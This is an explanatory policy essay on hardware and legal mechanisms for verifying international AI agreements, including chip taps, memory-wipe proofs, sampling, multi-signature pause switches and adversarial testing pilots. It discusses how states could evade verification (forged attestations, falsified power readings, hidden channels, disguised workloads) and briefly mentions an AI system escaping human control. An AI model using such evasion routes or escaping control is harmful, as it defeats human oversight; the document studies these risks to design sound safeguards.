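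Some hardware proposals would build the old distinction between training and inference into data centres. Scher and Thiergart found it especially promising to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, so text could get out but the much larger updates needed for training could not. They also list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development should start early. Either mechanism would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but wouldn't stop ten thousand agents from spending all day on AI research, which is inference. The owner of an inference-only chip also could not adapt it to a later rule.

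A more adaptable approach is to record evidence first and decide later which rule to apply. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers, without settling which workloads are allowed. *A System Overview* also separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so that one installation could serve many kinds of agreement. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya writes that technicians can retrofit taps to any AI data centre, at several levels of its network, and that inspectors could check the captured traffic long afterwards. Technicians can also replace a faulty tap without replacing the chips.

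This flexibility puts customers' privacy at risk, because a tap that records enough for any future rule may also store information about them, particularly if it keeps the traffic itself instead of fingerprints.

Governments can also make the law easier to change. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new act, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing could give a technical committee a similar power. That would fix a threshold that has become too high, but it would not help if the installed devices could measure only training and the danger had moved to inference.

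### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen. The National Security Agency had designed the chip and kept its cipher, Skipjack, secret. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data from which the government could recover that call's key. The receiving chip tested the block against a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and would not decrypt the call if the test failed.

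The government invited five outside experts to examine Skipjack, and in July 1993 they reported no significant weakness. In February 1994 the government adopted the system as a federal standard. That summer Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, based on tests of a prototype card that worked in the same way. The cipher had held up, but the 16-bit checksum was too short. It allows only 65,536 values, so a made-up block passes about once in that many attempts. At roughly 26 attempts a second, a computer would find a block that passes in about 42 minutes. A user could then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

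Blaze's discovery harmed the government's plan, which already faced strong opposition from companies and civil liberties groups, but it did little harm to callers because it did not help eavesdroppers. Hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper telephones, and by 1996 the scheme was effectively dead. Everyone, including the police, was better off learning about the flaw before millions of telephones depended on the chip. Learning about it before the government adopted the standard would have been better still, because the length of the checksum was built into the hardware.

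Clipper disappeared within about three years, so it is a poor example of a bad design becoming permanent. But buyers could do without it, and free encryption software was already spreading. A company that needs the most powerful AI chips has few other suppliers, so a flawed function in those chips could survive much longer if the US government made it compulsory.

Clipper's failure still influenced the debate in 2025, when Nvidia's security chief cited it as an argument against kill switches. If an early AI verification chip failed as publicly, officials might distrust later designs even if they had little in common with it. A flaw in a laboratory prototype would be less embarrassing.

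### Can updates correct the mistakes?

Designers can allow for later corrections. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose making the secure processor beside each AI chip updatable, so that an update could close a security hole or replace a limit on training with a limit on inference. They expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules, so the first chips would probably need such updates.

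The difficulty is getting owners to install the updates. An owner who wants to cheat will leave open a hole that makes cheating possible. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could stop the AI chip from working unless the owner installs new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. An update could change the interval.

This would repair the chips, but it would also give whoever signs the updates the same power that an operating licence would, and let them add restrictions the owner never accepted. If updates are voluntary, the flaws most useful to a cheat will remain. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together hold the power to change the rules. Who holds that power matters as much to the owner as the quality of the code.

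Updates also could not fix some parts. In 2019 a security researcher revealed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and Apple could not repair it in phones already sold. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the mechanism that detects tampering and wipes the chip's secrets would be separate from the secure processor, so that nobody could sabotage an owner's chip by triggering it remotely. But someone would probably have to repair any weakness in the chip's sealed case by hand.

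Updates work best for correcting software and numerical limits. They cannot add a sensor the chip lacks or lengthen a checksum built into the silicon.

### Attacking designs before anyone depends on them

Before shipping a system, designers can also pay people to try to break it. Two pilots in 2026 are attempting parts of this for workload verification, and one also covers location.

Amodo Design's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Harmless rounding errors complicate recomputation because they can make the same model give slightly different answers to the same question. Amodo is dealing with this by using a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A trusted copy of the model starts from the same random seed and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) that the original should produce. Small differences are normal, but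 a persistent pattern of them suggests that the operator ran something else. In the paper's tests, about 300 tokens were enough to identify almost perfectly when someone had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. The method would catch a company cutting corners in this way, but a state trying to hide a training run would be harder to catch.

Amodo has also tested how to prove that an operator has erased a computer's memory, so that no undeclared work can continue from one period to the next. The method in Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* works as follows:

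1. The inspector sends the computer a starting number.
2. The computer calculates a long series of values from it, each depending on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The inspector asks for values from random places in the memory and allows very little time for each answer.
4. A computer that has kept something else in its memory will be missing some values and will not have time to recalculate them.

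Let q be the number of calculations that a cheat can perform before the deadline, and γ the smallest number needed to recreate a missing value. The test is secure only if

q < γ.

Amodo's processor performed 40.9 million calculations a second, so with a deadline of one thousandth of a second, q was 40,900. Amodo set γ at 65,536. A processor twice as fast could perform 81,800 calculations by the deadline and might pass the test without erasing everything. Amodo considers the deadline generous, so the real margin is probably wider. The inspector can also raise γ in software, but if chip designers or treaty drafters had fixed it permanently, faster processors could have defeated the test within a few years.

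Amodo estimated that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without the disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The disk in its experiment was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full write. Few companies would accept a day's stoppage for every check. Amodo is now considering data centres that keep storage away from the chips, which is much easier to arrange before construction than afterwards.

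Amodo also had to correct its own work. Its first calculation left out part of the security requirement, which is that every stored value must be hard to recreate. Otherwise a cheat could delete the easy ones and use the freed space. Amodo fixed the error by publishing new figures. If the same error had been in a hundred thousand installed devices, a government might have exploited it without anyone else noticing.

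The second pilot belongs to Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops location checks and power monitoring. It is installing equipment on two servers with sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in a government-funded European research institute, where the chips will keep doing their normal work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes tests of claims about where the computing takes place, how the chips are used, and which model they have loaded. Separate devices will measure power and network traffic and attest to the software, and another computer will compare all of this with a signed list of declared jobs, so a cheat would have to make several instruments give consistent false readings.

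The host institute's experts will try to break the system, and Lucid will not see their plan beforehand. They may forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data through hidden channels or tamper with the hardware. Lucid has promised to publish the results, including the failures, under rules fixed in advance. Its targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10%, detecting any unauthorised move of the chips, and repairing every serious vulnerability the testers find. The project is due to last 18 months and has no results yet.

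Unlike the experts who reviewed Skipjack, these testers will attack a whole working system. Lucid Computing acknowledges that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, that the equipment cannot detect undeclared computers, and that the system is not good enough for a treaty. Some doubt would remain even if the testers found no flaws, because a public team has an incentive to report what it finds, while an intelligence agency may keep a flaw secret for later use.

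More testing of this kind would be useful. According to Lucid, Amodo's review of the field found significant progress on algorithms, but found that the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security were behind schedule. Adversarial testing of recomputation had not begun. Lucid offers qualified researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results, though its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee AI chips to test.

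Legislation could impose requirements before these tests are finished. Lucid has allowed 18 months to find out whether its system works on sixteen chips, while the June text of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 12 months to impose the Act's requirements on exports.

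## Can the infrastructure be limited to functions that are hard to abuse?

Testing can find flaws in a device before anyone depends on it, but a device that works as intended can still help a government spy on a rival or cut it off. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed limits on what verification infrastructure can do, whoever controls it. Most of these limits would make cheating somewhat harder to detect or stop. Nearly all are still at the research stage, so the evidence consists mainly of designs, calculations and a few precedents from nuclear arms control.

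### Devices that report but cannot stop a chip

The simplest limit is to leave out remote disabling. A chip, or a device beside it, would sign statements about the chip's location or what it has run, and would contain no mechanism for slowing the chip down. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed putting a secure processor beside each AI chip, argue that processors set up only for verification would give governments no new coercive power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, add that the owner would always know what the processor was verifying and could refuse an illegal demand.

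A refusal would make the other side suspicious, but the computers would keep running while diplomats argued. This protection is much weaker inside a country, because a government can pass a law requiring its own companies to answer.

Verification works almost as well without the switch, but Aarne and Petrie describe one exception, the "missing chips problem". Suppose a country declares a million chips and later reports losing 5,000 of them in a warehouse fire. A licensing office could refuse to renew their licences, and then it would hardly matter whether the fire was real. Without licences, inspectors would need to see the remains, so an agreement would have to require owners to keep broken chips until someone had counted them.

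The political threat to this limit comes from people who want the equipment to do more, such as the supporters of export controls who already want operating licences. An update could add a switch to a device that shipped without one. Petrie and colleagues think the best protection would be to leave out any mechanism for forced updates, although owners could then leave security holes unpatched.

### Answers to agreed questions only

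A verification system can also limit what the other side learns. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began working on a way to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from nuclear weapons. A full measurement would have revealed secrets about the weapons' design, so the engineers put the detector and its computer behind an "information barrier" and showed the inspector only a green or a red light. Green meant that the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

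The engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the project ended in 2002 without an agreement to use them. The barrier also meant that the two sides had to settle whether the box itself could be trusted. The Russians had to be sure that an American box leaked nothing, and the Americans had to be sure that a Russian box did not show green for everything.

Petrie and colleagues propose a similar method for workload verification. Each secure processor issues a signed receipt for the work its chip has done. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 4 × 10²⁴, 5 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations to the same model. The processors add up the receipts to get 1.2 × 10²⁵. They then sign a statement that the model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only this statement leaves the data centre.

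Receipts can also show that something did not happen. If a data centre can do 100 units of work in a month, and its receipts show 60 units of serving customers, 25 of weather simulation and 15 of idle time, no capacity remains for a secret training run. If the receipts add up to only 90, the owner has to explain the other 10.

A location check can be equally narrow. The chip could time its own signals to a trusted server without identifying itself, and sign a statement that it is inside the permitted area. If the server does the timing instead, the secure processor can delay its replies so that they prove the chip is in the permitted area without revealing its location more precisely.

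This works only for claims that engineers can define precisely. No chip can certify that a model is "safe", and a chip searching software for security holes runs the same computation whether its user plans to repair or exploit them. For vaguer claims, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a representative of the other side study the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. An AI agent might one day do this instead and report only its conclusion.

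Inspectors can also combine narrow answers to learn more than any single answer reveals. If they can choose a new threshold each time they ask about the size of a training run, each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possible sizes. Ten answers can narrow the range to about a thousandth of the original, and twenty to about a millionth. An agreement therefore has to fix which questions inspectors may ask and how often.

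That restriction may be hard to maintain in a crisis. A red light doesn't show what caused it, and a government that sees one will want to send people to investigate. If the agreement has no procedure for that, the government may demand much wider access or declare the agreement over.

### The Oxford scheme

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, has the most detailed plan for getting narrow answers about workloads. As in Harack's sketch, hardware makes fingerprints of the code and data, the owner keeps the originals, and a neutral data centre later tests them. The report describes two ways to make the fingerprints. One uses the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have. The other leaves the AI chips unchanged and adds single-purpose devices to the network, which record a fingerprint of all the data that passes through it.

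One reason to use separate devices for verification is that AI chips are hard to inspect. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and engineers know of no way to examine them all without destroying the chip. Taking dozens of chips apart would not prove that the next one is identical. But engineers can photograph the circuits of some much older and simpler chips. Most verification devices do not need the fastest circuits, so the two sides could make them together in an older type of factory or test them afterwards.

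The Oxford report estimates that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new functions inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of computing power. It also says that the cost and difficulty of using the network devices at scale remain unclear.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives a similar ranking. Some external devices could work with existing AI chips, while the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chip. Functions inside the chip would give the clearest view of its work, but they pose unsolved technical problems and depend on suppliers that one side may not trust. Narrower equipment may therefore be easier to build as well as harder to abuse. But Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around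 both external devices and functions inside the chip until there has been substantial further research.

"Single-purpose" needs a strict definition. A network switch that makes fingerprints also carries the traffic, so whoever controls it could stop the data centre. A passive optical tap would fit better with the rule that devices report but do not control, because it only copies the signals and cannot interrupt them on command.

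The scheme takes time and storage. Owners have to keep enough of their data to prove later what the fingerprints represent. The parties can choose how soon the checks take place. A delay of several months would protect plans that lose their value with age, but it would give a cheat a head start of the same length.

The neutral data centre is likely to be the hardest part politically. Both sides would have to bring their most valuable models to one building, which would make it an unusually attractive target for spies. They would have to agree on where to put it and who guards it, and an army might refuse to send anything there. The report recommends keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive military equipment so that inspections are easier to accept. It also suggests studying data centres in containers, which an army could move to a secret place after inspection.

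### How many records would inspectors have to check?

Repeating all of a country's computing would require as many chips as the country used in the first place. Baker and colleagues propose recomputing only part of the declared work on trusted machines. Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false and that inspectors pick n records at random. Their chance of picking at least one false record is

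1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. More generally, if a fraction f of the records is false, they need about 3 ÷ f checks for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million if 1% are false in both cases.

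But the share of false records may be much smaller than 1%. Suppose each record covers one chip for one hour, and a country secretly uses 1,000 chips for a month. The false records would make up 1% of the total in a data centre with 100,000 chips, but only 0.01% in a national total of 10 million chips, where inspectors would need about 30,000 checks. A neutral data centre with 1,000 chips of the same type could finish those checks in 30 hours. The checks would cover about 0.0004% of the country's computing that month.

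The owner must not know in advance which records inspectors will pick, or it could falsify only the others. Both sides can choose the sample together after the owner hands over the fingerprints. Each commits to a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers, and a program combines them to select the records. Neither can steer the choice, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

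Rounding errors will sometimes make honest records fail too. If one honest record in 1,000 fails, inspectors who check 300 have about a 26% chance of accusing an innocent owner. If they instead check 600 and raise an alarm only after three failures, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2%, and they still have a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies 1% of records.

Sampling cannot find work that was never recorded, so Baker and colleagues also want inspectors to account for all known computing capacity and look for hidden data centres. A cheat might also disguise forbidden work as something permitted. A rerun would match the record because the work really took place, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem.

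### Rules that no government can change alone

Some agreements might have chips enforce rules, for example by stopping any training run from exceeding a certain size until the model has passed a safety test. This gives up the protection that comes from devices being able only to report. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would try to replace that protection with shared control. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that the people who set the rules be able to change them without new hardware.

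In the later design, the secure processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, inside the same sealed case, and sees the data and instructions that go in and out. Aarne and Petrie suggest the following procedure for changing its rules:

1. At the factory, workers load the public keys of several approvers, such as major states or groups of states, into the processor.
2. The processor accepts a new set of rules only if every approver has signed it.
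3. Each set of rules has an expiry date, so owners have to install the next one.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a group of other countries. In March, all three sign a limit on training runs, and the limit expires in June. In May, the United States wants a lower limit and China refuses to sign. Any two of the three can extend the old limit until September, so China can block the new limit but cannot, by itself, use the June deadline to force concessions from the others.

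Under the majority rule, two approvers could withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third. Requiring only one signature for an extension would prevent this, but a government could then agree to a stricter rule in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could sign statements about which rules they are running, though the owner might claim that the chips still running the old rule had been lost.

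Voting is an alternative to unanimity. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds at least four. If it holds fewer, the others could pass a rule that slows only the type of chip it uses, so Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto.

Unanimity protects a major power against its rivals but makes it hard to respond to new dangers, because the government most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. The most serious political obstacle may be that a government could secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign a repair, leaving every other country bound by limits it no longer obeyed. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the possibility of this could make rules inside chips unacceptable to important states.

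Designers could reduce the damage from a deadlock by giving every chip a minimum set of permitted uses that no approver can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside might always be allowed to run anything, and larger groups might always be allowed to run particular models that the approvers had judged safe. A hospital could then keep running its diagnostic model even if its government were in a dispute with the United States. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permissions, and a model that looks safe today might later prove dangerous.

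### Commands that reach every chip or none

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, proposed a remote off switch that cannot single anybody out. He preferred to regulate AI through legal liability, under which people would pay for the harm their systems caused. If something stronger were needed, the switch would allow the world's available computing power to be cut by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

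Large-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would not contain a serial number or the name of a country, so the same three would work on every device in the world. If an official tried to withhold them from India, an Indian engineer could copy them from anyone who had them.

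The three bodies might instead announce a pause and secretly give signatures to a favoured country. Buterin mentions an optional safeguard against this, in which the chip would require proof that the signatures are on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. Anyone else could then use them.

Vitalik Buterin's proposed "soft pause button" would not apply to consumer devices. He also argues that having to go online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* reports that he later responded to the senator's demand for a halt to data-centre construction by recommending an emergency pause button instead.

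This design removes most of the danger that one state will use the switch to blackmail another. But because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies can stop every chip by not signing. This might happen by accident, through a strike, a cyberattack or a dispute over funding. The table assumes that each body fails to sign in one week out of every 1,000, independently of the others. The figures are invented, and a war or a shared software fault could easily stop several bodies from signing at once.

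| Signatures the chips need each week | Bodies whose refusal causes a halt | Chance of an accidental halt within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one | 14% |
| Any two | Any two | 0.02% |
| Any one | All three | About 1 in 19 million |

The arrangement that best protects against accidents is also the hardest to use in an emergency, because all three bodies would have to agree to stop signing. Aarne and Petrie suggest the same principle for ordinary operating licences. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough to run a chip, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse.

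An all-or-nothing switch also cannot be used to punish only the country that cheats. If China broke an agreement, using the switch would stop American, Indian and European chips too. The switch is better suited to an emergency that threatens everyone, such as an AI system that has escaped human control. Even then, it would affect countries unequally, because a country with more old chips outside the scheme would keep more of its computing power. Governments might reasonably expect each other to stockpile such chips. The United States would also have to accept that three international bodies could halt its largest technology companies.

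The same principle works for location. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless they can reach a trusted server nearby. The chips do not identify themselves to the server, so its operator could shut down all the chips in a region but could not target one company there. The chips could also accept servers belonging to several governments, so that no government could shut down a region alone.

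### Designs that both sides can take apart

Each of these limits works only if the device does what its designers claim. The usual remedy for fears of hidden switches and false reports is to publish the designs and let both sides examine them. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial security chips may not be good enough, because their makers rush them to market and don't plan for attacks by governments.

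Publishing a design does not by itself ensure that it is hard to abuse. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published a method for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, that relied on fixed constants. The following year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants might also hold a secret that would let them predict the numbers. NIST did not advise people to stop using the method until 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it.

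Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify every choice to experts from the other side, which is easier if the two sides start from scratch. The kind of joint work that Chinese and American scholars have begun would suit the sealed case best, because methods for checking physical defences are less mature than methods for checking software.

Countries that cannot work together might each make their own secure processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the AI chip would lock if their outputs differed. Each country would then need to trust only its own processor. Both processors would also need to sit inside a protective case that both sides trust, perhaps with one country's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think duplication would be affordable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. But either side could stop the chip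 by making its processor give a wrong output on purpose, so a system meant only to report would contain an off switch. Raising an alarm instead of locking the chip would avoid this.

Dismantling a random sample of devices works only if a cheat needs to alter many of them. If one altered device among a data centre's 10,000 is enough to leak a model, an inspector who dismantles 60 has only a 0.6% chance of finding that device.

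Openness barely weakens verification when security depends on secret keys rather than a secret design. But companies and governments that would lose from openness might prevent it. The most advanced chip factories depend on trade secrets, and the Oxford report predicts that firms and their governments would intensely resist any joint inspection of production. That is another reason to keep the verification device separate from the AI chip and build it with older technology.

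### What could the law rule out?

Technical limits leave some decisions to people, so proposals usually add legal limits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues accept that regulating AI through chips could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommend that governments leave small-scale AI and non-AI computing alone, support methods that protect privacy, and use controls on computing only for dangers serious enough to justify acting in advance. They also recommend that governments regularly review which chips the rules cover and give the people affected procedural protections, such as ways to challenge a decision.

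Baker and colleagues set a rough threshold for scale by considering only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. This covers the development of leading models and very large services, but not the work of a university laboratory. The threshold protects most users but misses any dangerous work that needs less computing, and more such work will fall below it as algorithms improve.

A purpose clause would say what officials may use the system for. Aarne and Petrie recommend that an agreement deal only with genuine threats to international security, and that countries write protections into their laws or even their constitutions. A purpose clause would let a company sue its government for using workload records to collect taxes or investigate political opponents. It would do much less to restrain another country's intelligence agency, because the company would have little hope of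 winning a lawsuit there.

Expiry dates force legislators to decide again whether to keep a power, but their record in American surveillance law is mixed. The National Security Agency once used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, and Congress let that section lapse in March 2020. But Congress renewed Section 702, a power to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Because the circuits would outlast the law, an agreement would also have to cancel the keys or erase the firmware on the expiry date.

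Hardware can make an expiry date harder to ignore. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner sets a rule on its own chips for a fixed time and cannot withdraw it early. The chips can prove to others that the rule is in force. The rule then expires unless the owner renews it. Two countries could promise to renew a month before expiry, so a refusal would give the other side a month's warning.

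A ban on added functions is the most useful clause for a foreign buyer, but it must actually forbid them. The Chip Security Act's language on kill switches, for example, does not direct officials to require one, but it does not prohibit one either. Two technical measures would help enforce a ban. If the maker publishes its firmware and the chip attests to the version it is running, the owner can check that no update has added a kill switch. Ideally, the chip would also reject any such update automatically. The original plan for flexible guarantees included that restriction, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not achieve it, because engineers would first have to define a "kill switch" or a "backdoor" exactly and then write permanent firmware with no mistakes.

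National law can also change when governments do. If Congress barred officials from adding functions, it could later repeal the ban, and a Chinese buyer would have no say. A treaty would be harder to amend quietly, but infrastructure that governments install before an agreement would lack that protection. Legal limits are therefore weakest when foreign buyers need them most, so technical limits matter more for anything that ships early.

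### Would a system this limited enforce anything?

The main objection to all these limits is that a system that is hard to abuse may also be unable to stop cheating, since a signed statement, for example, cannot switch off a secret training run. The objection is correct about enforcement, but the device that detects cheating does not also have to stop it.

Earlier arms control agreements relied on detection. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could not disable a Soviet missile, but a government that found a serious violation could protest, impose sanctions or build missiles of its own. Aarne and Petrie propose the same approach for AI. If one side broke the rules or stopped providing proof, the other would retaliate, most obviously by leaving the agreement and resuming its own development.

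They also argue that an agreement based only on verification may be more stable than one with rules locked inside the chips. With verification alone, a state that discovers cheating can abandon the limits at once. If the rules are locked in, a state that has secretly learned to bypass them can get ahead while the others are still trying to unlock their chips.

The size of the head start can determine whether a government cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values the existing balance of power at 100, winning a race for AI dominance at 150, losing it at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If cheating gives the government a 75% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 × 0.75 × 150 − 0.1 × 100, or about 91, which is less than the 100 it gets by keeping the agreement. If its cheating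 goes unnoticed for longer and the chance of winning rises to 90%, the expected value rises to about 112, and the government will cheat.

So detection has to come early enough for the other side to catch up. Even after a violation is detected, the response can be slow. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty only in 2019. That five-year delay was tolerable for a class of missiles, but even a few weeks might be too long in a race between AI systems that improve their own successors.

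Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that near-real-time verification would be fast enough, because a cheater could escape a response only by gaining a decisive advantage within perhaps hours. Davidson has more recently warned that a delay of several days could be fatal, which would leave much less time for verification. The slower versions of the Oxford scheme, which protect secrets by checking records months later, would then be unsuitable for the most dangerous kinds of work. They could still verify a limit on ordinary training runs, while power meters and connection monitors gave faster but cruder warnings.

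Detection followed by retaliation also does not work against terrorists, who have no agreement to lose. But the government of the country where they operate can arrest them or disconnect their computers, so no foreign government needs a switch to stop them.

If the parties do want remote disabling, they can still decide who controls it. The Oxford report observes that the state under inspection could run the licensing system itself, in view of the other side. Each government would hold the keys for the chips in its own country. During an agreed pause, each would stop issuing licences and prove this to the others, though Petrie and colleagues note that proving that nobody has issued a licence is technically harder than proving that somebody has.

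This arrangement would let governments carry out a pause without giving any of them a way to coerce another. It would not make an unwilling government comply, and it would give every government more power over the companies and people within its borders. It would work only if the manufacturer handed over control of the chip's firmware along with the licence keys. Otherwise an American manufacturer could issue an update that restored its own control, which would let Washington override the Indian government's decisions about the chips.
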